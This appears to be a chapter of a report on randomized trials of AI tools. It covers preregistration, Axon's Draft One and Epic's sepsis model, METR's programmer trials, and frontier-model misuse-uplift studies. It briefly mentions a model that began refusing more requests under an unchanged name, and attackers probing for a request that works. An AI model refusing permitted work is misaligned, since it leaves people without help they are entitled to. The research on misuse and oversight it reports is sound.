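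Wang and Baiocchi propose a more elaborate version in which some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose access at random times. Researchers can then see whether people use the tool better or worse with experience, and whether they decide worse after losing it than if they had never had it. However, splitting people among so many schedules makes each estimate less precise.

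Using routine records to measure outcomes usually saves more money. Collecting data is often the largest cost of an evaluation, and Jacobzone and colleagues point out that using an agency's existing records can remove most of that cost. Records from before the trial also help explain differences between people, which makes the estimates more precise. But records can take work to use. The Dane County researchers had to link five databases that different offices kept for different purposes. Records also have to measure the right thing, which is why the Colorado child protection trial used hospital visits instead of the agency's own findings of abuse.

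A newer idea is to replace some participants with a language model that predicts how they would behave. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) tested this on two completed trials of encouraging people in Sweden and rural Ghana to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They gave several models a description of each participant and the encouragement that person had received, and asked how likely the person was to get vaccinated.

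Predictions made without data from the trial itself were often very poor. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for the test. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

The researchers then trained the models on a fifth of each trial's participants. The predicted vaccination rates became much more accurate, but the models were largely copying that small sample, including its chance errors. In the Swedish sample, payment had appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points, and the models trained on it predicted 1.6 to 2.8 points. Their predictions of the effects were no more reliable than assuming that no treatment worked. The trials' estimates of the real effects were imprecise, so this test could not have detected a small amount of skill. The models included GPT-4o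 and smaller open ones, and stronger models might do better. Still, a model that predicts how many people will get vaccinated may not predict how many more would do so if paid.

This matters especially for trials of AI advice, because they test how a judge or clinician will respond to a new tool, and records from before its introduction contain no examples of that response. A simulated trial could help find confusing instructions or check a planned analysis, but its estimate of the effect should not replace one from a real trial.

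Language models can help more safely if every participant is real. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) gave a model pairs of participants and asked which was more likely to have a given outcome. They counted how often the model picked each participant and used that score to adjust for chance differences between the groups. If the scores predict outcomes poorly, the adjustment gives them little weight, and random assignment still protects the estimate from bias. In a trial of whether free access increases citations of scientific papers, the model compared papers using their abstracts, and in one setting the adjustment improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have.

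Gains that large may be unusual. In the Swedish vaccination trial, Batistoni and colleagues found a gain equivalent to at most 15% more participants, and a simple regression using four survey questions did almost as well. A 15% gain would reduce the sample needed in the earlier example from 17,300 people per group to about 15,000. Language models might produce larger gains where agencies have long written files, such as caseworkers' notes, that ordinary regressions cannot easily use.

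## How preregistration and independent analysis change what a result is worth

A finished trial usually produces dozens of comparisons, and the people who report it decide which to emphasize. If they decide after seeing the results, chance alone may give them something to report. At the usual 5% significance level, a test of a tool with no effect has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive. For *k* independent outcomes, the chance of at least one is

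**1 − 0.95^k**

If an AI tool has no effect and a trial tests independent outcomes at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for 10 outcomes and 64% for 20. Some of those false positives would make the tool look harmful. The chance of at least one that makes it look helpful is 22% for 10 outcomes and 40% for 20.

Outcomes in real trials are often correlated, which lowers these figures. If 10 measures always rose and fell together, the chance of a false positive would stay at 5%. But researchers also choose among age groups, follow-up periods and statistical methods, and readers may never learn how many combinations they tried. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests keeps the overall chance of a false positive below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. Naming one primary outcome in advance avoids that drawback.

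### Four safeguards against different failures

Preregistration lets readers check whether the published outcome is the one the researchers originally chose, and whether a registered trial was ever published. Readers can't make the first check if the trial is registered too late, as happened with the trial of the French website Bob Emploi.

A registration may list the outcome only as "crime in the patrolled areas", leaving open which crimes count, over how many weeks, and how to handle missing records. A detailed analysis plan specifies these choices in advance. Such a plan could have fixed how to combine the six measures in the Colorado child protection trial, where the choice affected whether the result was statistically significant.

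Independent analysis guards against a conflict of interest. A company could choose a flattering measure when it writes even a detailed plan, then follow that plan exactly. An outside team has less reason to choose that measure, although it may want a striking result for its own reasons.

Open data helps other people find mistakes and try different analyses. Court and health records are often confidential, but published totals can be enough for a second analysis, as they were for the developers' patrol trial in Los Angeles.

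### Axon's claims about Draft One

Draft One is a program that drafts police reports from the audio from an officer's body camera. Its maker, Axon, also dominates the US market for body cameras. The officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. A language model then turns a transcript of the audio into a narrative, with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the draft and signs it.

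The best-known claims about time savings come from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. In Police Magazine, a Fort Collins sergeant reported an 82% decrease in the time spent writing reports. Axon's *More time for what matters* (2025) gives the department's saving as 67%. A report that once took an hour would take about 11 minutes at the first figure and 20 minutes at the second.

Axon also lists a 61% reduction in Leon County, Florida, and 50% in Campbell, California. It puts the total saving at 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports, or about 22 minutes each, and says that users complete a survey that asks whether they saved time. The 82% figure also came from officers' own estimates, according to Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer interviewed in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*

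### A registered trial in New Hampshire

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial of Draft One with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use the tool and 43 to write reports as usual. The outcome was the time from opening a report in the department's records system to submitting it, measured for 755 reports. The researchers had no outside funding and declared no conflicts of interest, although Barter was a lieutenant in the department.

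In the registered analysis, reports took 30 minutes less with Draft One, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. The control group averaged 111 minutes, so a saving of 82% would be 91 minutes, which is inside the interval. The registered result alone therefore does not contradict Axon's figures.

The problem was a small number of extremely long times. A report that an officer opened on one shift and submitted on the next would count as taking many hours. The researchers had planned the trial assuming a standard deviation of 47 minutes, based on the department's past records, but in the trial it was about 519 minutes. With that much variation, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a saving only if it was at least about 111 minutes, which was the control group's entire average.

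Adams and colleagues then ran analyses they had not registered. The most informative one used the logarithm of each time, which keeps every report but gives extreme times much less influence. It estimated a saving of 2%, with an interval from about 20% less time to 20% more. That interval does rule out savings of 67% or 82% in the total time for a report.

They also repeated the comparison without the reports that took longest to write and again found no significant difference. These comparisons are less reliable because they exclude reports based on writing time, the outcome being measured. Suppose Draft One cuts the time for a report from 70 minutes to 50. In a comparison limited to reports under an hour, that report would count only if the officer had the tool, and it would raise the tool group's average.

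The unregistered log transformation is easy to defend because the shape of the data gave a reason to use it, it is a standard remedy, and it did not turn a null result into a positive one. Adams and colleagues also compared how writing times changed in each group, using a year of reports (6,084 in all), and again found no significant effect. They describe this check as outside the registered plan in their abstract but as part of it in their results section. A public registration allows readers to check which description is correct.

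Barter told Proof News that officers probably spent the time they saved on checking and correcting drafts, and still had to enter data that the tool could not handle. Officers often have to make a separate entry for every witness, suspect and piece of property. Draft One may therefore save time on the narrative without saving much on the whole report. But a 67% cut in narrative time would fit the trial's interval only if the narrative took up less than about 30% of total report time. A department that wants officers back on patrol sooner needs to know how the tool affects that total.

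Anchorage's police also decided against adopting Draft One after a three-month trial. The department had hoped for significant time savings, but a deputy chief told city officials that "we did not find that to be the case", according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). Adams warned against giving the Manchester result too much weight, telling KQED that it covered "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time". That trial also tested the 2024 product, built on GPT-4, and a newer version might do better.

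### Officers who believed they had saved time

After the trial, Boehme, Adams and colleagues surveyed the same department's officers for *Writing at the speed of hype* (2025). Among those assigned to Draft One, 48% said it had saved them time, but their views of its speed, usefulness and effect on quality did not differ significantly from the control group's. Favorable opinions of the tool may therefore have reflected expectations as much as experience.

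In the RTI International podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, Adams said of the officers' reported savings that "we know that is empirically not true". That goes too far for individual officers, because an average effect near zero is compatible with some saving time and others losing it. Barter's explanation is that a draft reduces the mental effort of writing, which feels like saving time. Less effort could be a real benefit, but it would not put more officers on the street. A survey like Axon's cannot distinguish reduced effort from saved time.

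### Are the reports any better?

Axon also tested the quality of Draft One's reports in *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*. Twenty-four outside experts rated 59 narratives written with the tool and 59 written without it, not knowing which was which. They rated the two groups similarly for completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and rated the Draft One narratives higher for terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019).

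Corrected for the five tests, these p-values become 0.17 and 0.10. The same experts rated the same narratives on every scale, so the ratings were not independent, and two favorable results out of five are less unusual than they would otherwise be. Axon also did not randomly assign the tool, which is a bigger problem. It selected the narratives from customers who had agreed to share data, and the officers who used Draft One may have used it for different incidents or been better writers to begin with.

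In a newer study, Adams and other researchers asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate 80 reports from a randomized trial. As before, the raters did not know which reports involved AI. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ clearly, but they rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate (p = 0.038). Adams called the accuracy result the most important one in the study, in comments published by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes such tools.

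The same correction should apply to this study. Accuracy was one of six scales, so its corrected p-value is about 0.23. All six estimates were unfavorable to Draft One, and the researchers calculated only a 3% chance of all six falling on the same side if the tool had no effect. But that calculation wrongly assumes the scales are independent. Random assignment makes this study more informative than Axon's, but neither establishes that the tool makes reports much better or worse.

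### A vendor's accuracy figure that did not hold up

A claim about accuracy is easier to check than a claim about time saved, because researchers can test it on stored data. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports their result, an AUC of 0.63.

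The gap came mainly from how each team defined sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had relied on billing codes and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so the model could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after doctors had acted.

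This definition comes closer to showing whether the model notices patients whom doctors have missed, which is what a hospital wants to know. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently. Preregistration would not have solved this problem, since Epic could have registered its definition, followed the plan and published the same figure. The more useful question had to come from people with a different interest in the answer. Later tests supported their result, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a combined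 AUC of 0.65 for the original model.

Epic released a revised model in 2022 that addressed several of the criticisms. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Independent analysis can confirm a company's claims as well as correct them, and confirmation gives the company stronger evidence to show its customers.

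Even this test may have favored the model, because it followed Epic's recommendation to leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. By Epic's count, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

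### Heart trials before and after registration

The broadest evidence on registration comes from outside AI. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onward. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

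Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to call that outcome the main one, about half of these trials could have reported success, close to the 57% that did in the earlier period.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new drug to help, and the funding institute had become more involved in running trials, so both may also have contributed. They ruled out a difference in placebo use, since similar shares of earlier and later trials used a placebo for comparison. Industry had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, and all but two of those had null results. Commercial support evidently does not guarantee a favorable result when the outcome measure is public in advance and a government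 institute oversees the work.

### Trials that journals never see

Registration can also reveal trials that nobody published. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) includes every trial run by two of the largest US "nudge units", government teams that test small changes such as reminders and redesigned letters. It compares these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with nudge trials in academic journals. On average, nudges raised the share of people who did what they encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

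DellaVigna and Linos estimate that about 70% of the gap comes from journals' preference for significant results, made worse by small samples. Suppose a nudge really raises participation by 1.4 points, but each trial is small enough to have a standard error of 4 points. An estimate must then reach about 7.8 points to be significant. If journals publish only significant increases, every published trial will report more than five times the true effect, even if every researcher is honest. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges themselves.

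The same could happen with AI tools if agencies and companies publish only their successful pilots. A registry would at least show how many trials began.

### Registration without a detailed plan

A registration helps only if researchers follow it and readers check. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, 130 of 389 (33%) medical trials with a clear registered outcome had changed at least one primary outcome by publication. Another 92 trials had registered only after they ended. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, a review of earlier studies, found discrepancies in a median of 31% of trials.

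In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) checked 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of *p-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one is significant. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias. Trials that also had a detailed analysis plan showed less of both, but the plans may not explain the whole difference, because researchers who write them may be more careful anyway.

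Many plans also leave out decisions that turn out to matter. Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, read 195 plans from 2011 to 2016, mostly for social science experiments. They judged that 77% defined the main outcome clearly and 68% gave the exact statistical model. Only 25% explained how to handle missing data, and 8% how to handle extreme values, the problem that made the registered analysis of Draft One so uninformative. In 14 projects the published model differed from the planned one, and only one paper disclosed the change.

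A useful plan for a trial of an AI tool would therefore include rules for extreme values, missing records and software updates during the trial. The researchers can test the plan on old records before the trial starts. In Manchester, testing the plan on the past year's reports might have exposed the problem with very long times.

### Who evaluated what

The table lists the main cases. "Unclear" does not mean that the researchers registered nothing.

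| Case | Built by | Run by | Analyzed by | Fixed in advance? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail score | State | State courts | Outside researchers | Comparison chosen afterwards | Small, brief rise in releases |
| Virginia sentencing score | State commission | State courts | Outside researchers | Comparison chosen afterwards | No robust fall in crime |
| Dane County bail score | Foundation-funded researchers | County and Harvard lab | Harvard lab and colleagues | Unclear | No detectable effect on new arrests |
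| Los Angeles patrols | Researchers, some with company ties | Police and researchers | Same researchers | Unclear | 7.4% less crime, from a non-random comparison |
| Shreveport patrols | Police | Police | RAND | Unclear | No significant difference |
| Philadelphia patrols | Software company | Police and researchers | Outside researchers and a police official | Unclear | No significant difference |
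| Chicago police list | University researchers | Police | RAND | Comparison chosen afterwards | No detectable gain in safety |
| Allegheny County child protection score | University researchers | County | Stanford team; later, two developers and a colleague | Unclear | Different children investigated; narrower racial gap |
| Colorado child protection score | Unclear | County | Grimon and Mills | Six measures, but not how to combine them | Less harm on a combined index |
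| Bob Emploi | Bayes Impact | French employment service | Ben Dhia and colleagues | Registered after the results | No detectable effect on employment |
| Swedish job recommender | Researchers | Employment service and researchers | Same researchers | Unclear | 0.4 points more employment |
| Swedish breast screening | ScreenPoint Medical | Screening program and researchers | Trial researchers | Primary outcome and margin | 44% fewer readings; cancers between screenings not unacceptably higher |
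| AI Consult, 2025 | Penda, using OpenAI's model | Penda | Korom and colleagues, with OpenAI | Unclear | Fewer errors in notes |
| AI Consult, 2026 | Penda, using OpenAI's model | Penda clinics and researchers | Agweyu and colleagues | Primary outcome | No detectable benefit to patients |
| Draft One | Axon | Manchester police | University researchers and a police lieutenant | Outcome and main model | No detectable time saving |
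| Epic's original sepsis model | Epic | Michigan hospital | Michigan researchers | Test on stored data | AUC of 0.63, not 0.76 to 0.83 |

Developers or their commercial partners helped analyze the Los Angeles patrols, the later Allegheny study, the Swedish recommender and the 2025 study of AI Consult. All four evaluations reported at least one favorable result, while many of the others found no effect. These cases can't show whether independence explains the difference.

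The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the results depend on who ran them. The two Penda studies, for example, seem to disagree mainly because they measured different main outcomes. The Swedish researchers built their own recommender and still reported only a small gain. Outside researchers may also choose to study tools whose claims look doubtful, and companies may cooperate most readily when they expect good results.

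The Epic case comes closest to a fair comparison because both sides calculated the same measure for the same model, but the patients and the definition of sepsis differed. To isolate the effect of independence, a developer and an outside team would have to analyze the same trial without seeing each other's results. Researchers would need to repeat this across many trials.

### What these safeguards cannot do

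Estimates from a registered trial can still change when researchers revise their work, as those for injury visits did in the Colorado trial. So readers should check which version of a paper a vendor or news report is quoting.

Developers should still have a role in the trial, since they know best how a tool works and how it fails. Without the kind of help Penda gave its clinicians, an outside team might test a badly installed tool and blame the software. One solution is to let developers help with training and technical problems and explain what the logs mean, while an independent team holds the outcome data and runs the registered analysis. The contract should give that team the right to publish whatever it finds.

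Registering a poor measure doesn't improve it either. A police department testing Draft One could register supervisors' approval rate for reports as its primary outcome. In Adams's newer study, supervisors approved about 22% of reports with or without AI. But they tended to rate the AI-assisted reports as less complete, which is plausible because the tool works from sound alone and cannot describe what an officer saw. Equal approval rates would therefore be weak evidence that the reports were equally good. Comparing a random sample of reports with the body-camera video would cost more, but it would measure whether the reports were true.

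## What the trials can and cannot tell us about deploying frontier models

A randomized trial can help a health ministry decide whether patients would do better if its clinics used a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time), because that question concerns one use, one group of people and an average effect. A trial is less suited to helping a company or government decide whether the model is safe to release at all. The safety of a release depends on every use that anyone finds for the model, including deliberate misuse, and possibly on events too rare to occur in any trial.

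For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had studied how access to a language model changes what people can do. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed aimed at least partly to measure how much a model could help an attacker. The median study had 110 participants.

### Good test scores and poor help

In Bean and colleagues' randomized study of 1,298 members of the public, language models working alone identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of test scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). A health service that relied on the models' own score would have greatly overestimated how well its patients would do with them. The gap does not show whether a chatbot helps, because that depends on how well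 people do without one.

Hua and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the patient's first message. Medical tests usually describe the case well, while a patient's first description may be vague or mistaken. The researchers wrote four cases that began harmlessly and became alarming, and ran each once on three models. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned diabetes and a skipped insulin shot. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions.

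A short instruction to ask questions first reduced that number from 9 to 0. Even then, only one of the three models began by asking the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. Four invented cases are weak evidence of how often real conversations go wrong, but they show that a few lines of instructions can change a model's behavior. A trial's result therefore depends on those instructions as well as on the model.

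*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on biology benchmarks predict practical help for beginners. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks. About half were randomly assigned to use frontier models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet only. Frontier models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, but 5.2% of the people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

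Only nine people completed the sequence, so the comparison is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. The trial is good evidence that the benchmarks poorly predicted how many beginners would succeed, but it does not show that the models gave no help.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

Experienced programmers also misjudged how much AI was helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial that Becker, Rush and colleagues ran for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. Because the programmers had listed the tasks beforehand,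 AI could not change which tasks the trial counted.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast | −24% |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The programmers had a favorable impression of the tools that the measurements did not support, as did the police officers in Manchester who believed that Draft One had saved them time. Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on familiar code, and that later models might well speed up the same work.

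METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

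A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if participants hold back the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. Across all ten, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 19.2, or by 66%. If the programmer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 5%.

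METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and some worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

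One remedy would be to randomly assign people instead of tasks, so that each programmer used AI either for everything or for nothing. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but the heaviest users of AI would be even less likely to join. METR is also considering giving everyone the same set tasks, which would be somewhat less realistic, and running shorter experiments, possibly with higher pay.

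A public agency has an advantage over METR because it can often decide which staff receive a tool. Dane County, for example, did not have to find commissioners willing to work without a score. But this advantage shrinks once staff depend on the tool, so an agency that wants a comparison should start one before it gives everyone access.

### Results about a model nobody uses anymore

The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient that July. A journal accepted the paper in June 2026. By July 2026, Hua and colleagues were using a ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5.5 to illustrate their argument. Agweyu and colleagues describe the trial's result as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

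A model can also change during a trial. Halfway through the data collection for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Anthropic released a new model and the researchers let participants use it. Only 11% did, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results. Changes are harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests under an unchanged name. Hua and colleagues had to identify one of their three models by a label that OpenAI can point to a different model at any time.

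If an update reaches everyone in the tool group at once, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing service instead of one model. If the update reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group receive different treatments.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout a study and treating the result as evidence about one configuration. It also sets a significance threshold of 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%, for new claims about cause and effect. The stricter threshold would reduce the number of false positives, but a trial with the same power would need about 70% more people and would usually take longer. If an agency's supplier updates the model every few months, a trial at the usual threshold may be more useful, because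 the agency could no longer be able to buy the tested version by the time a larger trial ends.

Keeping the model fixed during a trial makes the result easier to explain and the study easier to repeat. If the agency lets the supplier update the model, it should record the date of every change.

### One model, many uses

A bail score does one job, whereas the language model in Kenya commented on almost everything that brings people to a clinic, and the same model could draft benefit letters or summarize police files. Agweyu and colleagues regard the choice of a primary outcome for such a tool as an open question. A measure tied to one disease misses most of what the tool does, while deaths and hospital stays are too rare in primary care for most trials to detect a difference.

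A good trial result in a clinic is therefore weak evidence that the same model will work well in a benefits office. Nobody can run a trial for every use, so agencies will have to concentrate trials on uses that affect many people or where mistakes do serious harm. For other uses, they must rely on cheaper evidence, including trials of similar uses.

### Control groups with their own chatbots

A clerk in the control group of an AI trial may have a chatbot on a phone, whereas a patient in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that participants can use AI tools after hours, and that search engines increasingly show AI-written answers to people who did not ask for them. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots on the laptops and network they provided, but 4 of the 76 people in their control group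 still reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions. In Kenya, a software error briefly gave some control-group officers access to AI Consult, which affected 45 consultations.

Such use makes a helpful tool look weaker. Suppose a model prevents 10 errors in every 100 cases handled by someone who uses it. If 80% of the tool group use it and 30% of the control group use an equally good chatbot of their own, the trial measures

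**10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 5 fewer errors per 100 cases**

Whether this is a flaw depends on the decision. An agency choosing whether to buy a tool should compare it with what staff already do, including their use of chatbots, so 5 is the right number for that purpose. It is too low for a regulator who wants to know how much AI changes people's abilities, because the control group already gets part of the effect. The comparison also changes over time. A tool that beats ordinary practice in 2025 may add nothing in 2027, even if it works as well as before, because ordinary practice by then includes something similar.

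The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring control groups' AI use and offering an amnesty at the end, so that people can admit to using AI without penalty. A trial in a public agency should at least ask both groups about any chatbots they used on their own. Honest answers would show how much the groups' AI use differed.

### Earlier findings that may not hold

In many of the earlier trials, people often disregarded the tool. In Kentucky, the median judge overrode about two-thirds of the recommendations to release. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that the court in Dane County went against the score's recommendation in just over 30% of cases. Staff might override a much stronger model less often, because they trust it more or no longer have time to check it.

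If staff overrode a tool less often, its effects would be larger. By the formula from the first section, a tool that changed eight times as many decisions would do eight times as much good or harm, if the average effect of a changed decision stayed the same. So a trial that found no harm from a tool that staff mostly ignored is weak evidence that a tool they usually follow would do no harm.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, could remove the override altogether. An agent might read a benefits claim, request missing documents and send out a decision before any official has looked at it. The trials of scores and advice did not test this. In Dane County and Colorado, human decision-makers did at least as well as the score alone would have, but the scores used only part of the information those people had. A model that reads the whole file might do better than the official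 in ordinary cases. Human review would then improve the average result less, and its main value would be catching rare, serious mistakes, which trials are poorly suited to measure.

Agents also weaken the ethical case for running trials without consent, because that case rested partly on an official still making the decision. A trial could start with the agent proposing actions for a person to approve, and later let it act alone where mistakes are easy to reverse. Results from the first stage may not hold in the second, because the first stage tested the agent and the person together.

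Other findings depend less on how good the model is. Bail probably changed the behavior of few defendants in Dane County, and most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. A better model would face the same limits unless it found different people to help or different ways to help them. In Denmark, job advice stopped working when most job seekers received it. More persuasive advice could make this problem worse by leading more people to compete for jobs in the same occupations.

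### Why no trial can rule out a rare disaster

Suppose a model causes a disaster with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no disasters in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible is the one at which that record would still occur 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

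The 3 appears because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−np) when *p* is small, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound on the true rate.

| Uses without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the rate | Disasters the bound allows per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 6,000 |
| 4,693 | 6.4 in 10,000 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The second row matches the tool group in Kenya, where reviewers attributed no serious event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also consistent with up to about 640 such events per million patients. The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because only 52 clinical officers treated those patients and reviewers may have missed a link between the tool and a serious event.

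The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation for a frontier model. If thousands of offices use the same model, one faulty update can produce the same mistake in all of them on the same day. A million uses before the update provide little evidence about what happens after it. Attackers are also not a random sample of users, because they search for the one request that works. The trial's *n* is effectively zero for any disaster that requires conditions absent from the trial.

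Researchers who run trials of misuse cannot recruit real attackers, so they study students or professionals instead. They also have to choose a few routes to harm to test, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that finding no effect on one route does not rule out an effect on the others. A trial also measures how well people use a model now, while a decision to release it depends on how well they will use it after years of practice as well.

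A trial that finds a model substantially helps attackers would be a strong reason to restrict it, but a trial that finds no such help is much weaker evidence for releasing it. A decision to release also needs tests that deliberately search for failures, limits on what the model can do without approval, and monitoring that can detect problems early enough to withdraw the model.

### Trials that can keep up

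For judging whether a model improves a service, four designs suit a technology that changes quickly. Each has a serious weakness.

A rollout in random order leaves no control group once every office has the tool. An agency can measure longer-term effects if it still keeps the tool from a randomly chosen 5% of offices when the rollout ends. But a small held-back group makes the estimate less precise. With 100,000 people assigned individually, a split of 5% and 95% produces a confidence interval about 2.3 times as wide as an equal split. Staff in the held-back group may also use their own chatbots, and leaving them out becomes harder to justify as evidence of a benefit grows.

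An agency that cannot keep people from using AI can instead invite a randomly chosen group to receive training or free access, as the French employment service did with Bob Emploi. Nobody has to give up a tool, which avoids METR's recruitment problem. But the invitation must change how many people use AI. If use rises only from 40% to 60%, the measured effect is diluted fivefold. The required sample grows with the square of that dilution, so the trial needs about 25 times as many people as one in which everyone follows their assignment. The result also doesn't measure the effect on people who would have used AI anyway.

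A standing trial keeps a control group through every update and randomly assigns some people to each new version as it arrives. None of the trials described so far used this design. A chain of clinics with 10,000 patients a month might randomly assign 80% of them to the current version, 10% to the new one and 10% to care without AI. The clinics could make the new version the standard one if it did well and withdraw it if it did badly.

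The weakness of a standing trial is that it tests each version on few people. If treatment fails for 2% of patients with the current version, one month of data would probably reveal a problem with the new one only if its failure rate were above about 3.5%. Combining data from several versions gives a more precise estimate for the service as a whole, but one bad release can go unnoticed among several good ones. Clinicians who switch between versions may also carry habits from one to the next.

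Researchers can run a new model on the cases from a finished trial and calculate bounds on how its decisions would have compared with the human ones, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did with Llama 3 and the Dane County bail data. This takes days instead of years, and the model's decisions don't affect anyone. But the bounds are for the defendants and practices in the original trial, which may have changed since. If the old data are public, as the Dane County data are, the outcomes may also be in a newer model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is.

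The largest gap in the old data is that no judge or clinician saw the new model's advice. An agency could still use the data to reject a model that is clearly worse than its staff, then test the remaining models on a small, randomly chosen share of new cases.
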